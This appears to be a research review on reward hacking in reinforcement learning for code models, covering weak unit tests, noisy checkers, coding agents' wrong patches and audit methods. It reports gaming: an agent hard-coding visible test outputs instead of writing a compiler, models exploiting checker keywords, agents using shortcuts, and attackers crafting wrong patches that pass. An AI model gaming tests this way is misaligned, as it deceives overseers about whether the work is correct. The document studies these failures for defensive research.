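MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a widely used collection of short tasks like this one, averaging 3.1 tests per task. MBPP+, from the EvalPlus project, adds automatically generated tests for many of the same tasks, averaging 105.4 per task. In the experiment, a small model wrote programs before training, and 15.3 percent of those that passed MBPP's tests failed the extra ones.

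### Two arms that differ only in their tests

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps of GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. One arm rewarded programs for passing MBPP's own tests, while the other used the extra tests from MBPP+ instead. The tasks, settings and amount of training were the same, and each arm had five runs with different random seeds. The study then repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

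The test of ability used 292 tasks that were not in the models' training: 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection. Each trained model wrote eight programs per task, and a program counted as correct if it passed the extra tests, whichever arm the model came from.

During training, 58.8 percent of Qwen's programs passed in the arm with weak tests, and 50.4 percent passed in the arm with strong tests. On the held-out tasks, the strong-test arm scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well within the study's preset margin of 1.5 points. Most of the weak-test arm's extra reward therefore reflected easier tests, with no comparable loss of ability.

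That margin was generous, though, because training improved the models by only about 2 points on these tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. With five runs per arm, the experiment could not reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

An average can also hide harm on particular tasks. On 47 held-out MBPP tasks where the weak tests had known gaps, Qwen scored 1.6 points higher after training on the strong tests than after training on the weak ones, and on the other 81 tasks it did equally well after either. But the evidence of any harm is weak, because five tasks accounted for 60 percent of that difference and DeepSeek showed a 1.4-point difference in the opposite direction.

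### What the weak tests accepted

Call a program an *apparent* wrong acceptance if it passes MBPP's tests and fails the extra ones. Qwen's five runs on the weak tests produced 2,821 of these. They made up 8.8 percent of all the programs it wrote and 15 percent of those that earned a reward. (The paper once describes the 8.8 percent as a share of rewarded programs, but its other totals fit only if it is a share of all programs.)

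Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, so the study checked all 2,821 programs against written rules. It classified 47.57 percent as wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36.4 to 60.5 percent. The interval is wide because many of the programs come from the same few tasks.

Many of the others failed because of flaws in MBPP+. One of its tasks is almost the same as the example above. MBPP+ takes the expected answers from a reference solution that has a bug, so they are wrong in 48 of the task's 102 extra tests. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, although the longest run is 1. Another task is to write a function of whole numbers, but three of its tests use decimals, which crash correct programs. In a third task, the result often depends on whether an empty expression has balanced brackets, which isn't specified in the task description. Some correct programs were also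 too slow for the extra tests' large inputs.

Over several versions of the rules, the truly wrong share fell from 68.84 to 59.91 and then 47.57 percent as the study found more flaws in the tests. The share was 45.37 percent for DeepSeek and 62.78 percent for Llama, whose programs got a less thorough check. A wider checker can therefore overstate how many errors a narrower one misses, here by a factor of about two.

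Much stronger models could often spot the truly wrong programs just by reading them. Given one such program from DeepSeek-Coder or Llama and one correct program, GPT-5.6 rated the correct one higher about 96 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 90 percent of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged programs it had written itself, it rated the correct one higher only 62 percent of the time, and a rival model did no better on the same programs. Stronger models' errors may be harder for any reader to spot, but the two sets of programs also differed in other ways.

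### An audit before training

Before training, the study estimated on which tasks the weak tests would reward wrong programs. The original model wrote 16 programs for each task, and each program ran against both sets of tests. A task's *leakiness* was the share of programs passing MBPP's tests that failed the extra ones. If ten programs pass MBPP's tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

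Leakiness predicted which tasks would have more apparent wrong acceptances during training. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that were apparent wrong acceptances was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama.

On the 77 training tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9 percent of Qwen's rewarded programs were apparent wrong acceptances, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the apparent wrong acceptances, though some of those repairs would have to be made to MBPP+.

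Sixteen samples are too few to establish that a task is clean. If only one passes the weak tests and it also passes the strong ones, the measured leakiness is zero, but the true value could be almost anything. Programs written during training later revealed gaps in 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean. These added little to the total, so the audit was better at finding the worst tasks than at certifying good ones.

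### Signs that the errors came from before training

The study concludes that training rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones, although it could have. In 11.9 percent of the groups in which Qwen wrote at least one passing program, every passing program was an apparent wrong acceptance, so all the positive advantage went to programs that fail the stronger tests.

Even so, their share of the rewarded programs hardly changed. For Qwen it averaged 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference that could be chance. Llama's share was also flat, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. If a model had been learning to exploit the weak tests, its share should have risen.

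The models also did not converge on a single trick for passing the tests. On the task that produced the most persistent wrong answer, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. A search of the accepted programs found no signs of code written to fool the tests.

The most direct evidence that most kinds of error predate training comes from the original models. The study sampled new programs from all three on 11 tasks, chosen because trained models kept making a characteristic error on them. Among programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, the original models made the same error at least as often as the trained ones on 9 of the 11 tasks. Other ways of combining the three models give 7 or 10. In one exception, a task about removing names that start with a lower-case letter, the error's share of these programs rose from 50 percent before training to 94.5 percent after, so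 training may have strengthened some errors. Because the comparison includes only programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, it can't show whether the errors became more common overall.

To see whether exploitation would appear later, the study trained DeepSeek and Llama again for 800 steps, with three runs per arm. It tracked the share of groups in which every passing program was an apparent wrong acceptance, and found no significant rise in any run. The result is weaker for Llama than for DeepSeek, because the test would have missed a rise of about four points over the full Llama run 63 percent of the time.

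### Whether the number of wrong acceptances rose

The percentage of programs that passed the weak tests rose in all 15 of the original runs. The share of those passing programs that were wrong stayed flat at 15 percent, so the number of wrong programs that passed also rose.

Let $G$ be the percentage of all programs that pass both sets of tests, and $s$ the share of rewarded programs that are apparent wrong acceptances. As a percentage of all programs, apparent wrong acceptances are then

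$$W = \frac{s}{1-s}\,G.$$

If $s$ stays at 0.15, $W$ is about $0.18\,G$, so every additional 10 points of correct programs come with 1.8 points of apparent wrong acceptances. If covered errors are the programs that the weak tests reject, the displacement ratio is exactly $s$, or 0.15, as the simple selection mechanism predicts.

For Qwen, $s$ rose slightly, and so did the pass rate. These averages imply that $W$ rose by at least 5 percent between the first and last quarters of training, but the paper doesn't give the pass rate for each quarter, so the full increase is unknown. For DeepSeek, $s$ fell during the 400-step runs, and $W$ may have fallen too.

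The 800-step runs allow a better estimate. The table gives changes per 100 steps, in percentage points of all programs. The study reports the top row, and the others follow approximately from its figures for the changing shares, combined with average levels from the 400-step runs:

| Change per 100 steps | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Programs passing both sets of tests | +0.75 | +1.26 |
| Apparent wrong acceptances | +0.07 | +0.17 |
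| Truly wrong programs that passed | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Apparent wrong acceptances therefore probably rose for Llama, by a little over one point across the 800 steps. The study's own estimate is similar, at 0.155 points per 100 steps, though one of its two methods can't rule out zero. DeepSeek's increase is too small to distinguish from no change.

Truly wrong programs barely increased, because their share of the rewarded programs fell as the pass rate rose. The displacement ratio is about 0.1 for apparent wrong acceptances but only 0.02 to 0.03 for truly wrong ones, below the 0.07 to 0.10 that simple selection would predict. Llama's figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with either a small fall in truly wrong programs or a rise of about one point over the run.

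Even a clear rise in wrong acceptances would not necessarily mean more bugs. If a program has one bug that the tests catch and another that they miss, removing only the first creates a new wrong acceptance, because the program now passes the tests but is still incorrect.

### Random errors in a checker

Several other studies found that models can learn from a checker that makes many mistakes, but most of these studies introduced the mistakes at random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while reversing some test results. In the main version, each time a task came up, they chose at random whether to reverse every result for a whole group of programs.

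The model scored 89.0 percent late in training when the results were accurate. On average, it stayed within 1 point of that score with up to 20 percent of groups reversed, and within about 2 points with 30 percent reversed. The statistical uncertainty at 20 percent allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Performance dropped substantially when 40 percent or more of groups were reversed.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this tolerance. Reversing every pass and fail in a group changes the sign of each program's advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

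$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A,$$

where $A$ is the advantage with accurate results. At $p = 0.2$, the average signal still points the right way at 60 percent of its strength, and at $p = 0.5$ it vanishes. Reversing results for individual programs did more damage. At 10 percent noise, the best score was 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups.

They treated MBPP's own three tests per task as accurate, both in training and in the final evaluation. Their scores therefore can't show whether a model wrote more programs that pass those tests but are wrong. They also state that their random errors do not represent a checker's persistent blind spots.

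For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* predicts a threshold at $J = 0$, where $J$ is again the checker's acceptance rate for correct outputs minus its rate for wrong ones. If $p$ now stands for the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, the simplest version of the theory says that $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so wrong outputs die out when $J$ is above zero and take over when it is below.

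The study tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with more than 10,000 Python tasks. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems:

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

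The threshold appears where the theory predicts. But the runs went through the tasks only twice, too few times to test the theory's prediction that noisy training would eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that prediction on smaller Qwen models solving school mathematics problems, and found that the gap in accuracy persisted despite substantially more computation. Tolerance of noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40 percent of questions reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

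Weak unit tests score well on this measure. In the preregistered experiment, MBPP's tests accepted about 18 percent of the Qwen programs that failed at least one set of tests. If they accepted every correct program, $J$ was about 0.82, and wrong programs should have been disappearing. But the wrong programs' share of rewarded programs stayed flat, probably because the gaps in the tests are systematic, so the same wrong programs pass every time.

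### Systematic errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly in their experiments on sums. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved on a single try after training:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
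| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the models lost only 3 to 6 points, far less than with any of the systematic errors. The same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

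A model can exploit a gap in the checker only after its outputs hit that gap in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that gap did not harm it. The checker must also reward the exploit reliably. When outputs containing "python" passed only 80 percent of the time, the models learned slowly but did not fully collapse, and at 50 percent they stopped exploiting the word.

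Accidental gaps in a checker can cause similar damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the labels a model assigned to examples. Models trained on it listed the labels instead of working out the rule, and from about step 250 their reward increasingly exceeded their true performance. In another case, five of ten runs collapsed because a language model judge accepted wrong outputs, most of them empty.

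### Why MBPP's gaps did less damage

The gaps in MBPP's tests are just as systematic as the ones that caused these collapses, but they are harder for a model to exploit. Writing "python" worked on every sum, whereas a program that ignores the last run of capitals earns a reward on one task and gains nothing from that mistake on a task about brackets or names. A single bad habit can't raise a model's reward on many tasks unless their tests share the same gap.

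The models also had little time to learn task-specific errors. The study's figures imply that Qwen wrote about 6,400 programs in each of its five runs on the weak tests. With eight programs per group, each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times in a run, or about six if training is doubled to 800 steps. By comparison, Egashira and colleagues used 128,000 answers per run, and the models in *Rate or Fate?* wrote about 164,000 programs per run. A flat share after three encounters with each task is weak evidence about what would happen after thirty.

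All three models in the preregistered experiment had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks called for short functions. A larger model might learn which inputs test writers tend to leave out and develop a habit that earns reward on many tasks. The experiment does not test this, and its 800-step runs reused the same 250 tasks, so they provide no evidence about longer programs or other kinds of tests.

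## Coding agents whose wrong patches pass the tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers train and test these agents on bugs from real software projects, which are far larger than the short functions in MBPP. The agent submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and receives a reward if the project's tests pass.

Auditors have found many wrong patches that pass the tests, both by asking models to write them and by checking the patches used to train agents. There is less evidence that training makes such wrong patches more common. Agents have learned to take more shortcuts during training, but in an experiment that tracked ordinary wrong patches, the share of passing patches that were wrong stayed level. The tests also reject many correct patches.

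### How tests judge a patch to a real project

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* says that a patch must pass every test in two sets. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and check whether the patch resolves the issue. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass on the old code and check whether the patch has broken anything else.

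SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed by hand. R2E-Gym, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith are larger collections for training. Such collections usually admit a task if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that this check shows only that a correct patch can earn the reward. Other correct patches may fail the tests, and wrong ones may pass.

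The programmers who fix an issue often write the tests too. According to *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who already have the fix usually write tests to catch the old bug if it returns, not to reject every other wrong fix. The tests may therefore miss damage to nearby code and some cases that the issue describes. In a task from pandas, a data analysis library, one patch passed every test but ignored one of a function's options. The tests also rarely check whether the new code is secure or easy to maintain.

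Liu and colleagues had a model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks from three training collections, including R2E-Gym. Such a patch earned the full reward on 30 percent of the tasks.

### Wrong patches written on request

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested how often a model could write a wrong patch that passes the tests, using 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects. For each task, the model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass without resolving the issue.

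Rajan checked whether the patches that the attacker had meant to be wrong actually were. A second model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as *hackable* if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference solution on at least one input. This check removed three of the 14 tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4 had passed the tests, because its only passing patches on those tasks were equivalent to the reference solution.

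| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference solution hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs. The last column is a stricter measure, because two correct patches can behave differently in cases the issue doesn't mention.

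The rates depend on the attacker because an attacker can miss a wrong patch that exists. A stronger model finds more, and so do repeated attempts. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run and 35 different tasks across all three. If every task had the same 58 percent chance of being hacked in each run, the total would have been about 45, so the attacker was mostly succeeding on the same tasks.

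When Rajan hid the reference solution that Sonnet 5.5 was meant to avoid, 28 of the model's 91 passing patches matched it, compared with 6 of 141 when the model could see it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one, though the model may also have remembered some of the fixes.

An agent in training sees neither the tests nor the reference solution and is not asked for a wrong patch, so it may write wrong patches that pass much less often than these rates suggest. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan's attacker got wrong patches past the tests on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8 percent. But when Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches that five leading models wrote there, model reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. That figure depends on what counts as wrong. An audit Rajan cites, which used different models and rules, rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts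 on DeepSWE.

Weak tests could also inflate public scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was 27.1 points for all tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests, whether its patch was right or wrong, so most of the 28.6-point gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

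### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan also checked patches that developers had used for training. SWE-smith's developers trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, on 5,016 records of an agent's work, and kept only those in which the patch passed the tests. This is rejection sampling, which also keeps any wrong patch that passes. Rajan ran the same kind of comparison on these patches and on those behind an agent trained on R2E-Gym, using one patch per task:

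| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches compared | 873 | 485 |
| Differed from the reference solution on a case the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Differed only on other cases | 41% | 59% |
| Judged wrong | 6.9% | 5.4% |

A model judged whether the differences on described cases made each patch wrong. Of 169 SWE-smith patches, it labeled 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included ordering and formatting. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong patches and labeled 32 others wrong. Both models therefore labeled 6.4 percent of the compared patches wrong, and at least one did so for 10.5 percent. No person checked these verdicts. The comparison left out patches identical to the reference solution, about 7 percent of those extracted from SWE-smith's data, so the share of all training patches would be slightly lower.

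Some of the wrong patches looked like ordinary mistakes. One set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, although the chosen setting was meant to prevent that. Another loaded only 400 of a program's 589 lexers, which split source code into meaningful pieces. Other patches looked deliberate because they treated the exact values used in a test as special cases.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) similarly distinguishes wrong patches that pass incomplete tests from passes that an agent gets by exploiting a weakness. An exploit can still produce correct code, for example when an agent finds the original fix online and submits it without having solved the problem.

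Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate of wrong patches when Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, worked on SWE-Gym tasks. Of 1,854 different passing patches, 26.1 percent were wrong. Two models agreed in judging about 37 percent correct, and the rest were undetermined. The count of wrong patches may be somewhat too high, because two of the researchers each checked 15 of them, and one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were.

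The two audits mostly covered different errors. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it changed behavior that the old code and the reference solution shared, so they were looking for newly introduced errors. Rajan's figures cover differences on cases the issue describes, which mostly reveal incomplete fixes. Neither audit provides an estimate of all wrong patches.

### Visible and hidden tests in larger programs

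Developers who ask an agent to build a whole program often let it run tests as it works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SpecBench* with 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check the features in a written specification one at a time, and the hidden tests use those features together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

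The measure is the gap between the shares of tests passed,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap varied widely and tended to be larger for weaker models and longer programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although the fit was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$). The paper's summary gives 28 points and describes this as growth in the gap itself rather than in its 90th percentile.

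Most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined were not deliberate. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, which passed that feature's tests but didn't work with the rest of the code. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

In a rare deliberate exploit, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead wrote a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded that compiler because it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

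Part of the gap may exist because combining features is harder, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for a database fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent mainly lacked feedback. But the gap for a compiler grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

Giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap either, and in some settings the gap grew. But a gap can grow while both scores rise, so the growth doesn't show that agents broke features that had worked before. The study also didn't train any models.

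### Side effects that nobody requested

An agent can complete a task and also do something nobody asked for. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for such cases in two benchmarks whose checkers inspect saved data. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses office forms. Abrich took runs known to be correct, added or removed an action by hand, and confirmed the effect separately before the checker returned a result.

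In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a shared dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sent the last request twice and still passed, because the checker matches requests to coworkers but doesn't count the requests. Harmful duplicates passed in 6 of the 48 tasks tested. The other affected tasks involved adding songs to a queue.

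WorkArena's form checker uses a script in the web page to detect changes to fields outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the script's record. When Abrich ran the checker once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs that had been edited to fill in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught some extra fields but still missed all 8 text fields and links to other records that the edited runs filled in last.

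The checkers were much better at catching missing or wrong work. AppWorld's checker rejected all 168 runs with such errors, while WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93 and passed the other 9, in which the omission was harmless. Abrich had read the checkers' code before designing the edits, so the counts show that the gaps exist but not how often agents would make errors that the checkers miss. Agents do make this kind of mistake, though. In AppWorld's own baseline data, agents sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs.

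Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task. They would give the duplicate and the correct run the same reward, so training would not directly discourage or encourage duplicates, and some would remain. But if agents that repeat uncertain requests also finish more tasks, training could indirectly make duplicates more common.

### Security and maintainability

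Code can pass functional tests and still be easy to attack. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 186 tasks with separate functional and security tests. An agent built on GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93.0 percent of tasks and the security standard on 28.5 percent. Functional tests miss many security flaws, but this result doesn't show that training on such tests caused any of them.

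Le and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model, with half the reward from unit tests and half from a security checker. As the checker, they tried a static analyser, which looks for known kinds of flaw without running the program, and a model trained to score security. With either one, the reward kept rising, but the share of new programs that both worked and were secure eventually fell. The final shares were 38.8 percent with the analyser and 29.5 percent with the scoring model. The share was 49.3 percent with their own checker, which runs simulated attacks on the program.

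A second narrow checker can therefore fail in much the same way as the first. But Le and colleagues didn't train a model on unit tests alone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the security rewards from that of the unit tests.

A model rewarded only for code quality can learn to write empty code or comments, which contain no flaws to detect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that this happened in the experiments behind REAL, the static-analysis reward that Le and colleagues used. REAL was designed to improve correctness, security and maintainability, but its developers measured security and maintainability in separate scenarios, so their results can't show whether one improved at the other's expense.

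A neat patch and a messy one get the same advantage in GRPO if both pass the tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) proposes ranking the passing patches by quality and giving more credit to the better ones. According to the reallocation argument, maintainability will decline under ordinary test rewards if writing maintainable code takes effort that could go into passing the tests. None of these experiments checks this by measuring maintainability or security before and after training on functional tests alone.

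### Correct patches that the tests reject

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

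In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For one issue in pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. In one task, the description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.

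OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named these weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while OpenAI's review with AI agents found 4.1 percent.

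Tests in training data also often reject correct patches. Zhang and colleagues checked 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks by writing alternative patches that fit the issue and running the tests on them. On 55 percent of the tasks, the tests rejected a patch that the team judged correct.

In a training sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had this fault, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. A task on which every patch fails gives GRPO no training signal, so strict tests can do more harm on tasks that the model sometimes solves. In one of these, the issue called for a warning without specifying its wording, but a hidden test required the original project's exact text. All eight patches in a group added a warning. Two used the exact text and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore favoured the original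 wording over other correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on two sets of tasks of equal size and similar difficulty. One set contained ordinary SWE-Gym tasks, and the other contained only tasks that had passed the audit, some after repairs. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The audited tasks still accepted many wrong patches, so the gain came from removing false alarms.

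### Whether training makes wrong patches more common

Zhang and colleagues also tracked wrong patches during training. They added tests to 143 of the audited tasks, based on wrong patches they had already found, and ran them on patches from an agent trained without these tests. The new tests rejected about 19 percent of the agent's passing patches throughout training. If more patches passed as training went on, the displacement ratio on these tasks was about 0.19, which matches simple selection and resembles the result for small code models. However, these tasks all had known wrong patches, and the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches that the audit could identify.

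Including the added tests in the reward changed little. In two runs, the agent's pass rate on those tests was only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained without them. Scores on new tasks didn't change detectably either, but the benchmarks' own tests can also pass wrong patches.

Liu and colleagues got a different result when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 steps. With the original tests, it never scored above 55.5 percent in 350 steps. Weak tests may have hurt training more here because the original tests for every task had accepted a plausible wrong patch, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to only about a quarter of their tasks. But most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use single runs, so part of the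 difference could be chance.

The evidence that training increases deliberate exploitation is stronger. The Qwen Team trained one model on tests alone and another with a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Without the monitor, a growing share of the successful attempts relied on shortcuts, and late in training the rate of success without them fell sharply even while the overall pass rate stayed high. The table shows the final averages across three versions of SWE-bench:

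| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% |

The monitor is also a checker with limited coverage. It penalised shortcuts and also counted them, so the 0.6 percent figure excludes any kind of shortcut it can't detect. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark where reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

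The most useful experiment on honest mistakes would be to train some agents with weak tests and others with strong tests on the same tasks, and to use a wider checker to count their wrong patches on new tasks before and after training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* ran a similar comparison on short functions, after Rajan had called for one in an early version of the audit. On real projects, Zhang and colleagues counted wrong patches only on training tasks, and Liu and colleagues compared scores without counting wrong patches.

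## How to detect that errors have moved

To find out whether training has moved errors, developers can count uncovered errors before and after training, then compare the change with that in a second model trained with a broader checker. They can also test the checker before training by giving it outputs they know to be wrong. Both approaches are difficult because uncovered errors can be so rare that detecting a rise takes thousands of outputs, and because the tests and model judges used to find them make many mistakes.

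### A comparison in five steps

The first step is to choose a held-out checker, one that never influences training, and to fix its version, prompt and thresholds before seeing any outputs. The definition of an error and how large a rise in errors would matter should be fixed then too. Developers who settle these things later can unintentionally end up with a checker that shows little change. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* fixed its margin in advance, but it scored both arms with the kind of tests used to reward one of them in training. A third set of tests would have been more neutral.

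Next, developers sample the model before and after training, with the same prompts and settings. Using the same prompts rules out a change in difficulty, and sampling the original model shows which errors it already made. Developers should also keep the outputs that fail the training checker. Otherwise, an old bug can look new when programs that contain it start to pass the checker.

Reviewers then look for errors without knowing which version of the model wrote each output, so their expectations can't bias the count. To find out whether the training checker covers an error, they can correct everything else in the output and run the checker on it. If the checker still rejects the output, it covers the error. Blinding works less well when training has changed the model's style, because reviewers can then recognize a version by, for example, its one-word answers.

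At least two reviewers should judge some of the same outputs. Two models judged whether each of the 169 suspect patches in Rajan's audit of training data was wrong, and they agreed on 79 percent. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. A third reviewer judged 40 of the patches and agreed with the first on 90 percent and with the second on 88 percent. But all three were Claude models, and the first and third were the same version, so they could easily make the same mistake.

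The fourth step is to adjust for length. Suppose 100 reports contain ten claims each and 50 uncovered errors in total, a rate of 5 percent. After training, 100 reports contain five claims each and 35 uncovered errors in total. The number of errors fell by 30 percent, but the rate per claim rose to 7 percent. The rate can also rise without new errors. If the model drops 500 correct claims and keeps the 50 wrong ones, the rate doubles to 10 percent. Developers therefore need the number of errors, the rate per claim and the number of correct claims. Displacement is easiest to establish when both the number of errors and the rate rise.

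Finally, developers train a control, which is a second copy of the original model that gets the same tasks and the same amount of training but is rewarded by a wider checker. If the errors that the narrow checker misses rise equally in both models, the likely cause is something the models share, such as the prompts. To show displacement, the model trained with the narrow checker must make more of these errors than the control and more than it made before training. The second comparison is needed because the wider checker may have created the gap between the models by removing old errors. Developers need to train each model several times, because runs with identical settings can end differently.

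### How many outputs the comparison needs

Suppose reviewers find no uncovered errors in $n$ passing outputs. The highest error rate $p$ that would still give this result 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. After 16, the MBPP audit's sample size for each task, it could be as high as 17 percent. These bounds assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60 percent of errors, the bound for 300 outputs rises to about 1.7 percent.

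Comparing two rates takes far more outputs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

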